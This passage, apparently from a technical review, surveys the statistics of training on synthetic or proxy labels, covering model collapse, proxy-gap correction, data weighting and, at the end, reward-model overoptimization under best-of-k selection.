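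and the minimum is at the weighted average $(1-\rho)\beta_T + \rho\beta_P = \beta_T - \rho\,\delta$. The coefficients are off by $\rho\,\delta$, so the excess risk is $\rho^2\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2$. The health-care manufacturer's blended index reduced the floor by the same rule, although it combined two measures for each patient instead of pooling different examples.

If $\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2 = 1$ and 10 percent of the labels are synthetic, the floor is 0.01. Adding more data with the same share of synthetic labels does not lower it.

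With limited data, the disagreement between the two groups also acts as label noise. Two examples with identical features can have different labels because they come from different sources, and this adds a variance of $\rho(1-\rho)\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2$ around the blended coefficients. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, no penalty and $\varphi < 1$, the excess risk is

$$\left[\sigma^2 + \rho(1-\rho)\|\delta\|^2\right]\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi} + \rho^2\|\delta\|^2 .$$

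The table uses a noise variance of 1, a squared gap of 1 and a synthetic share of 10 percent. The last column shows the result of discarding the synthetic examples.

| Examples per feature (n/p) | Excess risk, pooled | Excess risk, true labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.0210 | 0.0112 |
| 1,000 | 0.0111 | 0.0011 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0 |

Pooling true and synthetic labels helps while data are scarce and starts to hurt at about six examples per feature. Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse. That is correct in the limit, but in this example 1 percent would produce an error floor of only 0.0001, and the ordinary variance would fall to that size only at about 10,000 examples per feature.

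### The third term

Their general theorem covers ridge regression with any feature covariance. It treats the target gap as random, with mean zero and independent of the true coefficients. The excess risk is then the bias and variance that the model would have if every label were true, plus a third term. With $k_j = s_j/(s_j+\mu)$ for the fraction of a coefficient that the average fit keeps, and $v$ for the sensitivity to the training sample, the third term is

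$$\sum_j s_j\,\delta_j^2\left\{\rho^2k_j^2 + v\,\rho\left[1-\rho+\rho(1-k_j)^2\right]\right\} ,$$

where $\delta_j^2$ stands for its average. As data accumulate, every $k_j$ goes to 1 and $v$ goes to zero, which leaves the floor.

Dohmatob and colleagues derive this result with operator-valued free probability, a method for analyzing sums and products of large random matrices. The earlier four-part formula gives the same answer if one treats the blended coefficients as the proxy and the disagreement as extra label noise.

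When features outnumber examples and there is no penalty, the third term becomes $\rho(\varphi-\rho)\|\delta\|^2/[\varphi(\varphi-1)]$ for features of variance 1. It goes to zero as $\varphi$ grows, because a model that learns little from its labels also learns little of their error. (The paper's corollary for this case has the term approaching $\rho\|\delta\|^2$ instead, which contradicts its own general theorem.)

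### Do larger models suffer more?

Dohmatob and colleagues vary the model's size by replacing the original features with $m$ random combinations of them and fitting a ridge regression to those. In simulations with 600 original features and 500 examples, the largest models did best when the gap was small, but an intermediate size did best when it was large. A larger model can represent more of the true relation but also more of the gap. The theory predicts that once the model has more parameters than examples, further growth can instead make it less sensitive to synthetic labels, though some sensitivity remains.

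Experiments with neural networks support part of this. On MNIST digits, wider two-layer networks had higher errors than narrow ones when all the labels came from another network. In a language experiment, GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers were trained on children's stories written by a GPT-2 of the same size or smaller. The deeper models had lower test loss when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and higher test loss beyond about 30 billion.

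Those comparisons used only synthetic data. In separate experiments with mixtures, the error on MNIST levelled off, as the theory predicts. In the language experiment on stories, a larger synthetic share slowed the improvement, but no plateau had appeared yet. The paper predicts one later.

### Weighting the two sources

An analyst who knows which labels are synthetic can give them less weight. Suppose the fit minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the average loss on the $n_T$ true examples plus $\alpha$ times the average loss on the $n_P$ synthetic ones. With many examples per feature and features of variance 1, the excess risk is approximately

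$$\alpha^2\|\delta\|^2 + \sigma^2 p\left[\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_T}+\frac{\alpha^2}{n_P}\right] ,$$

and the best weight is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sigma^2p/n_T}{\sigma^2p/n_T+\sigma^2p/n_P+\|\delta\|^2} .$$

In the table's example with 100 examples per feature, the best weight is about 0.01, although synthetic labels make up 10 percent of the data. The resulting error is only about 1 percent lower than with true labels alone. As both groups grow, $\alpha^*$ goes to zero. (The weighting formulas printed in the paper do not reduce to its own unweighted result when $\alpha = \rho$. The ones here do, and they lead to the same conclusion.)

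Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that weighting avoids collapse only by discarding nearly all the synthetic data. But when true labels are scarce or the gap is small, the best weight on the synthetic data can be substantial. Choosing that weight requires estimating the gap, which takes some true labels.

### A chain of models

*Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) traces the gap in these formulas to earlier rounds of training. The first model fits true labels, and every later model fits labels produced by its predecessor, with fresh noise added. Each fit uses least squares on $n_0$ new examples, with $\varphi_0 = p/n_0$ and noise variance $\sigma_0^2$. After $G$ generations, a final model trains on $n$ examples labelled by the last generation's model.

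If every generation has more examples than features, each fit is correct on average about its predecessor's coefficients but adds an independent random error. These errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk, and for a final model without a penalty the excess risk is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\varphi}{1-\varphi} + G\,\frac{\sigma_0^2\varphi_0}{1-\varphi_0} .$$

The second part is the misalignment floor. One of the paper's simulations has 300 features, 600 examples per generation and a noise variance of 0.04, so each generation raises the floor by 0.04. If the true coefficient vector has length 1, then after 25 generations even a final model trained on unlimited data does no better than always predicting zero.

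Larger samples in later generations slow the accumulation. If the sample grows in proportion to the generation number, the generations' contributions fall roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After 100 generations, they add up to about 5 times the first one, rather than the 100 times reached with a constant sample size. Dohmatob and colleagues say that this only delays collapse. But if the sample grew in proportion to the square of the generation number, the total would never exceed about 1.65 times the first contribution.

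A ridge penalty on the final model also helps, because accumulated noise makes the coefficients too long. With features of variance 1 and plenty of data for the final model, the best penalty is the floor divided by the squared length of the true coefficients. After the 25 generations in the example, a penalty of 1 reduces the excess risk from 1 to 0.5.

The best penalty for true labels can be much too small when the training data include synthetic labels. *Model Collapse Demystified* shows this for features whose variances fall as a power of their rank. Least squares makes its largest coefficient errors in low-variance directions, so every direction contributes equally to the error floor. If the penalty shrinks with the sample size at the best rate for true labels, the final model learns more and more of the low-variance directions, and its error on the true target can rise as its sample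 grows.

### When the generator has too few examples

A generation trained on fewer examples than features also loses part of the signal. If there is no label noise and the features have variance 1, a minimum-norm interpolator keeps only the part of its predecessor's coefficients that lies in the span of its examples.

If every generation uses the same inputs, the loss happens once. The later models find nothing more to drop, and the bias relative to the true target stays at $(1-1/\varphi_0)\|\beta_T\|^2$. With new inputs each time, every generation drops a different set of directions, and the bias becomes

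$$\left(1-\varphi_0^{-G}\right)\|\beta_T\|^2 .$$

With twice as many features as examples, half of the signal variance is missing after one generation, three-quarters after two and 99.9 percent after ten.

A final ridge penalty cannot fix this, because the last generator's predictions lack information about the missing directions. Shrinkage helps only when the slope from regressing the true target on those predictions is below 1, and here it is 1.

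### Fresh true labels in every round

A developer who keeps collecting true labels can mix them with synthetic labels in each round. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) calculates how much weight the true labels should have when features outnumber examples. In each round, the same inputs receive new true labels and synthetic labels from the previous model, both with new noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The next model trains on $w$ times the true label plus $1-w$ times the synthetic one.

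For the minimum-norm interpolator with features of variance 1, the excess risk after many rounds is

$$\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{w(2-w)}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varphi-1} + \left(1-\frac1\varphi\right)\|\beta_T\|^2 .$$

Mixing changes only the variance, because the bias comes from the directions that the inputs miss, which are the same in every round. The best weight on the true labels is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide range of feature covariances. At this weight, the variance is 38 percent lower than with the new true labels alone. Any weight between 1/3 and 1 gives some improvement, but at a weight of 0.1 the variance is more than four times as large as with true labels alone, and with no true labels it grows without limit.

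Synthetic labels help here because the previous model retains information from true labels that the developer no longer uses. Garg and colleagues justify the assumption that old labels go unused by citing storage limits, legal duties to delete data and labels that go out of date. If none of these apply, keeping the old labels is better, since averaging the true labels from just two rounds halves the variance, a larger reduction than the best mixture achieves. When the true labels are collected only once and reused, the variance factor becomes $1/[w(2-w)]$, and the best weight is 1.

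With a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and weight $w$ on true labels, the average fit after many rounds equals that of a ridge regression on true labels alone with penalty $\lambda/w$, because each model shrinks coefficients that its predecessor has already shrunk. Putting more weight on synthetic labels therefore increases bias. For three common data models, including one with a single spike, the best $w$ lies between 1/2 and 1 and rises with the signal-to-noise ratio.

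### Pooling over repeated rounds

If true labels for every input are too expensive, some inputs can receive true labels and the rest synthetic ones, with the next model trained on the pool. *Strong Model Collapse* analyses this setup with many examples per feature. When a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is synthetic, each round multiplies the squared gap by $\rho^2$ and adds new variance, so the excess risk settles near $\sigma^2\varphi/(1-\rho^2)$. With half of the labels synthetic, each round reduces the error from the original gap to a quarter of its size.

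According to this formula, the repeated mixture should eventually beat a single fit to one round's true labels, but in the paper's simulations it did worse. One possible reason is that the simulations reused the same true labels, in which case later rounds would add noise but no new information.

With fewer examples per feature, pooling can fail completely. Garg and colleagues prove that for some aspect ratios, collapse is then unavoidable for the minimum-norm interpolator. The third term above shows where. With new inputs each round, features of variance 1, no penalty and $\varphi < 1$, each round multiplies the squared gap by

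$$\rho^2+\rho(1-\rho)\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi} .$$

If this factor is above 1, the error grows from round to round. With half of the labels synthetic, this happens when $\varphi$ is between 0.75 and 1. The corresponding factor for $\varphi > 1$ stays above 1 until $\varphi$ reaches about 1.31. Near $\varphi = 1$, an unpenalised fit amplifies any disagreement among its labels, including that between true and synthetic ones. A ridge penalty prevents this growth. At $\varphi = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, for example, the factor is about 0.1.

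### Synthetic data without a target gap

Synthetic examples can also differ from real ones in their inputs. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) studies this difference alone. Both sources have the same regression coefficients, so the target gap is zero, but their inputs may have different means and covariances.

With more examples than features and no penalty, the excess risk approaches

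$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left[(a_1M^\top M+a_2I)^{-1}\right], \qquad M=\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2} ,$$

where $\Sigma_s$ is the covariance of the synthetic features. The positive numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the covariances and sample sizes and add up to $1-\varphi$. The means do not appear, provided that the real dataset is not too small compared with the synthetic one. If $\mathrm{tr}(M^\top M)$ is fixed, the best synthetic data have a covariance proportional to that of the real data. When the two covariances are equal, the formula gives the usual variance, $\sigma^2\varphi/(1-\varphi)$, so a synthetic example is as useful as a real one.

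Rezaei and colleagues tested covariance matching as a way to select generated images. They trained an image network on 200 real CIFAR-10 photographs per class, with and without 800 generated images per class. Accuracy was 44.4 percent without generated images, 49.4 percent when they were selected at random, and 54.0 percent when they were selected to match the covariance of the real images. Adding 800 more real images instead gave 61.1 percent. The remaining difference could come from imperfect matching or from a target gap. The theory excludes a target gap, and Rezaei and colleagues leave the case of different coefficients to future work.

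### Stochastic gradient descent

Large models train by stochastic gradient descent, which makes a small correction to the coefficients after each example or small batch, instead of solving a least-squares problem exactly. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a version that uses each example once, in random order, with step sizes $\gamma_t$ that shrink during training. In this analysis, the target gap is fixed instead of random.

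The part of their error bound that does not vanish is

$$\rho^2\sum_j s_j f_j^2\,\delta_j^2, \qquad f_j = 1-\prod_t(1-\gamma_t s_j) .$$

Here $f_j$ is the fraction of the coefficient in direction $j$ that training has learned, and it plays the same role as $k_j$ in ridge regression. The bound also contains bias, variance and a noise term from the random mixing of sources. These three terms go to zero if the number of learnable directions grows more slowly than the sample size, and the remaining risk is of order $\rho^2\|\delta\|_\Sigma^2$. Li and Zou prove a lower bound of the same order, so this remaining risk is not an artefact of solving for the coefficients exactly.

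They also give a formula for how the floor depends on model size, again using random combinations of features. For a model with $D$ parameters, the floor is of order $\rho^2(1-D^{1-b})$, where a larger $b$ means that more of the gap lies in high-variance directions. At $b = 1.5$, the factor in brackets rises from 0.68 with 10 parameters to 0.97 with 1,000. The harm from adding parameters therefore levels off once the model can represent nearly all of the gap.

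The order of the data makes a large difference. If all the synthetic examples come first and the true ones last, the floor disappears, even with the same synthetic share. The synthetic labels then affect only the starting point for training on true labels, which gradually erases their influence. With a single feature, this start beats starting at zero exactly when

$$\delta^2+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P}<\beta_T^2 ,$$

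where $\sigma_P^2$ is the noise in the synthetic labels. With unlimited synthetic data and a nonzero $\beta_P$, the condition is that $\beta_T/\beta_P$ exceeds 1/2, the threshold that also decides whether more proxy data helps.

### Is collapse avoidable?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Garg and colleagues consider collapse prevented if the error stays bounded over many rounds. *Strong Model Collapse* counts even a bounded error as collapse if more data cannot reduce it to the level achievable with true labels.

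The rest comes from the assumptions about where the synthetic data originate and how much true data arrives.

| Synthetic source | True data | Error on the true target |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model, with a fixed share in one pooled fit | Grows with the dataset | Falls to a floor above zero |
| A fixed model, with a share that goes to zero | Grows with the dataset | Goes to zero |
| The previous model, with equal samples | None after the first round | Grows with each generation |
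| The previous model, with old data discarded | Fresh labels in each round | Usually settles at a finite level |
| The current model, with all data kept | A fixed share of each new batch | Goes to zero |

The last row is the result of Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. They repeatedly estimate the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. Each round adds a batch drawn partly from the true distribution and partly from the current estimate, without marking which samples are which. Let $\rho_t$ be the synthetic share of batch $t$, $n_t$ its size and $N_{t+1}$ the total number of samples once it is added. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when

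$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\rho_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty .$$

Any fixed share of true data is enough. If the batches are of equal size, a share that falls as $1/\log t$ is also enough, but one that falls as $1/\sqrt t$ is not.

Convergence can be very slow. If more than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean after $t$ rounds falls roughly as $t^{-2(1-\rho)}$. At a synthetic share of $\rho = 0.9$, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact minimum ratio of human to synthetic data as an open question for language models.

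Turgeman and Tirer's result is consistent with the squared-share floor because their synthetic labels come from the model being trained, so they get closer to the true labels as the model improves. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the source of the labels never improves. Which assumption fits better depends on why the synthetic labels are wrong. Errors from limited data can disappear as models retrain on more true examples. But if an outside model trained to predict health costs keeps supplying the labels for health needs, its error will remain.

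Whether the gap is fixed or random matters less for the floor than for whether a penalty can help. Dohmatob and colleagues average over random gaps and Li and Zou use a single fixed gap, but both find the factor $\rho^2$ in the floor. To see how it affects the penalty's benefit, suppose the features have variance 1, the true coefficients have length 1, and 10 percent of an unlimited dataset has labels that double every coefficient. The pooled fit is then 1.1 times the true coefficients, and a ridge penalty of 0.1 removes its error of 0.01 entirely. If the gap has the same length but a random direction, the best penalty lowers the error only to about 0.0099.

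## Correcting a proxy with a few true labels

Pooling true and proxy labels shrinks the target gap but does not remove it. An analyst with even a few true labels can instead try to estimate the gap and subtract it. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) works out when this takes fewer true labels than learning the true target without the proxy.

Without an assumption about the gap $\delta$, estimating it seems to offer no advantage over estimating $\beta_T$ directly, because both have $p$ unknown coefficients. Bastani therefore assumes that only a few of the features, $r$ out of $p$, affect the proxy and the true target differently. Travel websites, for example, have far more data on clicks than on bookings. People look at expensive hotels that they would never book, so price affects clicks and bookings differently, while most other features affect both in much the same way. The proxy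 and the true target can still each depend on every feature.

### Fitting the proxy, then the gap

The first step is ordinary least squares on the $n_P$ proxy labels, which gives $\hat\beta_P$. The second step uses only the $n_T$ true labels and estimates the gap with a *lasso*, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_{d}\; \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T}\left(y_i - x_i^\top(\hat\beta_P + d)\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|d_j| .$$

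The final coefficients are $\hat\beta_P + \hat\delta$. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the lasso moves each least-squares estimate toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that. A ridge penalty instead shrinks all the estimates by the same factor and sets none to zero.

Suppose there are 100 such features, 400 true labels with noise variance 1, and unlimited proxy labels. Using the true labels alone gives each coefficient a standard error of 0.05. The table compares two gaps with the same misalignment floor of 1, one where a single coefficient is off by 1 and one where all 100 are off by 0.1. The averages and the lasso use the best possible setting in each case.

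| Method | Excess risk, gap in one feature | Excess risk, gap in all features |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy labels alone | 1 | 1 |
| True labels alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average of those two fits | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Proxy fit plus lasso estimate of the gap | 0.015 | 0.247 |

The fit to true labels has no bias, but it adds a variance of 0.0025 for each of the 100 coefficients. The lasso avoids most of this variance when the gap is in one feature. A gap of 1 is 20 standard errors, so the lasso keeps it and sets most of the other 99 estimates to zero.

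When the gap is spread over all the features, each feature's share is only two standard errors. A penalty large enough to remove the noise would also remove much of the gap, so the best penalty is close to zero and the lasso barely improves on ignoring the proxy. A simple average of the proxy fit and the true-label fit does better.

The same reasoning explains why the number of features matters so little when the gap involves few of them. To keep out nearly all the noise, the lasso's threshold must exceed the largest of $p$ random errors, which is about $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ standard errors, or 3.0 for 100 features and 4.3 for 10,000. The resulting error depends on the square of the threshold, so going from 100 to 10,000 features only about doubles the number of true labels needed.

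### The general bounds

Bastani's theorems allow correlated features. They measure error as the sum of the absolute errors in the coefficients, in the worst case over all problems that satisfy the assumptions. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Error in the coefficients |
|---|---|
| True labels alone, least squares | at least $p\,\sigma_T/\sqrt{n_T}$ |
| Proxy labels alone | at least $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + p\,\sigma_P/\sqrt{n_P}$ |
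| Averaging the two fits, or pooling the labels with weights | at least the smaller of the two errors above |
| Two-step estimator | at most the larger of $r\,\sigma_T/\sqrt{n_T}$ and $r\,p\,\sigma_P/\sqrt{n_P}$ |

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gap's coefficients. Data scientists told Bastani that they often average the two fits or pool the labels with weights. The bounds imply that, even with the best weight, neither approach can improve on the better of the two separate fits by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

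An appendix extends the results to squared error, where the number of true labels needed grows as $r\log p$ instead of $p$. With 1,000 features ($p$) and a gap in 10 of them ($r$), that is about 69 labels instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The constants in the proof are large, so these figures show how the requirement grows, not how many labels a project needs.

The method also needs a lot of proxy data. The first step leaves small errors in every coefficient of $\hat\beta_P$, so the difference between $\hat\beta_P$ and $\beta_T$ is only approximately sparse. The guarantee requires $n_P$ to grow roughly as $p^2$ to keep these errors small, so it doesn't cover problems in which features and proxy examples grow in proportion. With more features than proxy examples, the first step would shrink every proxy coefficient, and the second step would have to correct all of them even if there were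 no target gap.

### Hotel bookings and diabetes

Bastani first tested the estimator on simulated data with 100 features, 1,000 proxy labels and 150 true labels. When the gap involved about ten features, the two-step estimator did almost as well as an ideal method that was given the gap in advance. When every feature had a randomly drawn gap, it did only slightly better than weighted pooling and much worse than the ideal method. Its advantage was much larger with 200 features and the same number of true labels.

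The hotel data came from Expedia and covered more than 2.2 million listings shown to customers, with 15 features each. That was enough to estimate the features' effects on clicks and bookings separately. The two sets of coefficients were nearly identical except for price, which reduced bookings far more than clicks.

To imitate a shortage of data, Bastani then drew samples of 10,000 listings and used half of each for testing. Every listing had both labels, but bookings were about a tenth as common as clicks and so provided much less information. The two-step estimator closed half the distance between weighted pooling, the best alternative, and a model trained on bookings in the full dataset. It identified price as part of the gap in about 70 percent of the samples. (The paper puts the booking rate at 0.005 percent, which would leave less than one booking in a typical sample. It also notes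 that always predicting no booking would be right 99.4 percent of the time, which implies a rate of 0.6 percent.)

In the medical experiment, the outcome was a diabetes diagnosis in both datasets. The proxy labels came from 980 patients at two larger providers, and the true labels came from 301 patients at the provider that would use the model. The data had about 100 features. The two-step estimator again ranked patients best.

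The estimated gap often included two diagnosis codes. Doctors recorded impaired fasting glucose for 4.6 percent of the proxy patients but only 0.6 percent of the target provider's patients, and obesity for 5.6 percent compared with 0.9 percent. Yet recorded body mass index did not differ significantly, and diabetes rates were similar, at 14 and 13 percent. A physician suggested that doctors at the target provider were less willing to make patients fast for a test, and that the staff who enter diagnosis codes had different habits. An analyst can therefore replace the obesity code with body mass index, which both groups of providers record in the same way.

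The method would probably work less well when health costs are the proxy for health needs, because access to care affects many of the recorded features.

### Fine-tuning after flawed labels

Developers with both kinds of label often train on the large flawed dataset first, then continue training on the true labels, which is called *fine-tuning*. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression this method can leave part of the target gap, no matter how many flawed labels there are.

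Their example has two main features with variance 1 and a huge number of weak features with total variance $\tau$. The true target is the first main feature. Half of the labels in the flawed dataset are correct. The rest are too high by $c$ when the second main feature is positive and too low by $c$ when it is negative. A model trained on many such labels therefore gives the second main feature a coefficient of about $0.4c$ instead of zero, and the misalignment floor is $c^2/(2\pi)$.

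After fine-tuning on $n_T$ true labels, the excess risk is still at least

$$\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau+n_T}\right)^2\frac{c^2}{2\pi} .$$

Fine-tuning reaches the coefficient vector closest to its starting point among all those that fit the true labels exactly. It fits them partly by slightly adjusting the coefficients of thousands of weak features, which leaves some of the error in the wrong coefficient uncorrected. With $\tau = 20$, at least a quarter of the floor remains after fine-tuning on 20 true labels. This lower bound falls to 1 percent with 180 labels, so fine-tuning can still work well with enough true labels. Bastani's lasso step targets gaps like the one in this example, which involves a single main feature, but the paper does not compare the two methods.

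Driss and colleagues propose using the true labels to choose among the flawed ones. In the theoretical version, the analyst fits a model to every subset of a given size, smaller than half the flawed dataset, and keeps the model that best predicts the true labels. As the flawed dataset grows, the excess risk goes to zero with as few as four true labels. Four can be enough because the analyst uses them only to choose a model, and the models' predictions in this example effectively differ in just two coefficients.

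This works because half of the flawed labels are correct. If every label followed the same wrong rule, no subset would contain the information needed to correct it. Searching all subsets is infeasible, so the method used in practice weights each training example and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower the trained model's loss on the true labels.

Driss and colleagues tested this method on reward models, which score chatbot responses by predicting which of two responses people would prefer. They trained on 155,577 comparisons by ordinary users. They set the weights using 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding, which came from expert annotators or automatic checks. On a separate set of expert-type comparisons, the weights lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557.

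Another test combined 45,000 human comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose labels agreed with human ones 68 percent of the time. Adding the Gemini labels without weights gave no improvement over the human comparisons alone, but the weighted mixture did better than either source.

When the number of expert comparisons was fixed, reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all of them. But the weights can overfit the labels used to set them. In one run that set the weights with 3,000 comparisons, the loss on new examples fell at first and then rose as the optimisation continued.

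### Borrowing relationships from simulated people

Sometimes there are no true labels, for example when a company wants to predict how its customers would answer a question nobody has asked them. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate each customer from what the company already knows about them. These simulations are often wrong about individuals, but they may still reflect how answers to different questions are correlated.

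One version of the method uses ridge regression to predict simulated answers to the new question from simulated answers to older ones. It then applies the fitted rule to real people's answers to the older questions. The simulated people provide $\beta_P$, and the real people provide the features. None of the real answers are labels for the new target.

Fan and colleagues tested this on film ratings by 500 people, holding out each of 250 films in turn. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.349 when GPT-4.1-mini simulated the ratings directly, and 0.406 when its prompt also included the person's real ratings of the other films. With the ridge rule, the correlation was 0.516. Across the datasets and types of simulation they tried, the best calibration method improved the correlation by 11 to 417 percent.

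The method assumes that the relationships between questions are similar for simulated and real people. If the language model exaggerates how strongly liking one film predicts liking another, that error becomes part of $\delta$. Holding out older questions tests the assumption for those questions, but a new question may differ from them. Correlation is also a lenient measure, because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number doesn't change it.

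### Several imperfect labels

Another approach that needs no true labels compares several imperfect labels for the same example. Suppose three models classify texts as positive or negative. Each is right more often than wrong, is equally likely to misclassify positive and negative texts, and errs independently of the others. The first and second models agree on 74 percent of texts, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent.

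A model's score here is twice its accuracy minus 1. Under these assumptions, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the scores for any two models, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The first model's squared score is then $0.48\times0.32/0.24 = 0.64$, so its score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 percent. The same method gives accuracies of 80 and 70 percent for the other two models, and none of these calculations uses true labels.

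Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, develop a more general method based on the same principle. Social scientists often use language models to label texts and then include the labels in a regression. Egami and Shin show how to correct that regression using three or more imperfect labels per text. They aim to get the coefficients and confidence intervals right, not to train a predictor. Taking a majority vote among the labels would not achieve this, because the remaining errors may be related to other variables in the regression.

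Their method allows error rates to vary between models and between texts. The models can share a source of error, such as difficult wording, if the observed features of the text capture it. Given the true label and those features, the models' errors must be independent of each other. With more than three labels per text, the analyst can partly test this assumption.

The assumption fails if all the models misread sarcasm in the same way and the features don't record sarcasm. In the extreme case, the three labels are identical copies of one biased label. They agree 100 percent of the time, and the calculation above would give each copy an accuracy of 100 percent. Egami and Shin contrast their method with existing ones that use a random sample of true labels and need no assumption about the errors of the imperfect labels.

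### How many proxies are enough?

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the choice of proxy as a sampling problem. Its framework, *Aligned-PAC*, extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to perform well on new ones. The extension also covers how many different proxies a learner must observe to perform well on unseen ones.

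A proxy in this framework consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples, and a threshold for acceptable loss. The designer specifies a probability distribution over proxies, and the learner receives a random sample of them. The goal is to minimise the probability that the model's loss on a proxy drawn from this distribution exceeds that proxy's threshold.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car model trained only to imitate human drivers. The model can lower its average loss by predicting ordinary trajectories more precisely, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. In Aligned-PAC, imitation and collision avoidance would be separate proxies, each with its own threshold. Once the imitation loss is low enough, lowering it further cannot make up for collisions.

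The strongest results are about testing a finished model. An evaluator needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ new proxies, and as many new examples, to estimate within $\epsilon$ the difference between the model's performance on the training proxies and on the whole family of proxies. No method has a better worst-case rate.

A simpler test takes a few examples from each of many new proxies and accepts the model only if its average loss on each proxy is within the threshold. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that with 120 proxies and 35 examples from each, a model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing if its true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5 percent of the proxies in the family. A good model can still fail by chance, especially if its true loss is close to the threshold on some proxies.

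Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the proxies that the previous models did worst on. They prove that a random choice among the resulting models satisfies every training proxy on average. The proof assumes that a single model could satisfy all the proxies by a margin, and that each round finds a nearly optimal model for the current weights. The method can also require many rounds. With 100 proxies and models that beat the thresholds by an average of 0.1 in each round, the theorem gives about 24,000 rounds as sufficient for 95 percent confidence.

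This result covers only the proxies used in training. The paper does not establish how many of them a learner needs to succeed on the rest of the family. If the learner chooses from a finite list of models and knows each model's exact loss on every training proxy, an elementary bound applies. With a million candidates, about 3,500 proxies are enough to estimate every candidate's failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. For large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful.

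All these guarantees are relative to the designer's distribution of proxies, and the theory has to assume that this distribution represents the intended goal. A linear example shows what happens if the whole family shares a mistake. Suppose there are $m$ training proxies, each with a target gap made up of a common part $\bar\delta$ and an independent random part with mean zero and average squared size $V$. A model that perfectly learns the average of the proxies has the following expected errors:

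$$\text{on the true target: } \lVert\bar\delta\rVert_\Sigma^2+\frac{V}{m}, \qquad \text{on a new proxy: } V+\frac{V}{m} .$$

With $V = 1$ and $\lVert\bar\delta\rVert_\Sigma^2 = 0.5$, going from 1 proxy to 100 lowers the error on the true target from 1.5 to 0.51. Adding more proxies shrinks the random part of the gap but not the common part. Testing on new proxies cannot reveal the common part either, because $\bar\delta$ does not appear in the second formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate the proxies, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model being trained.

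### What each method needs besides proxy data

| Method | True labels for the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani | A few, to estimate the gap | The gap involves few features |
| Driss and colleagues | A few, to choose or weight the flawed data | Enough of the flawed data is correct |
| Fan and colleagues | None | Simulated and real answers are related in similar ways |
| Egami and Shin | None | The labels' errors are independent, given the true label and the observed features |
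| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | None | The family of proxies represents the intended goal |

To learn the gap, all of these methods need either true labels or an assumption about how the proxies relate to the true target, because proxy labels alone are compatible with any $\beta_T$.

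## Selecting outputs with an imperfect reward

A proxy used only after training can also do harm, even when the model has learned from true labels. Developers often have a language model generate several answers to a question, score each answer with a second model and keep the one with the highest score. The score is the *reward*, and the procedure is *best-of-k selection*, where $k$ is the number of answers. The proxy target is whatever the reward measures.

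### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They needed a true target that was easy to query, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices between pairs of answers. As they selected answers more strongly by a small model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

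For best-of-k selection, the large model's score followed the curve $D(a - bD)$, where $D = \sqrt{\log k - (k-1)/k}$ measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The score falls slowly after its peak, so if the peak comes at 100 answers, the score returns to its starting value only at about 5 million.

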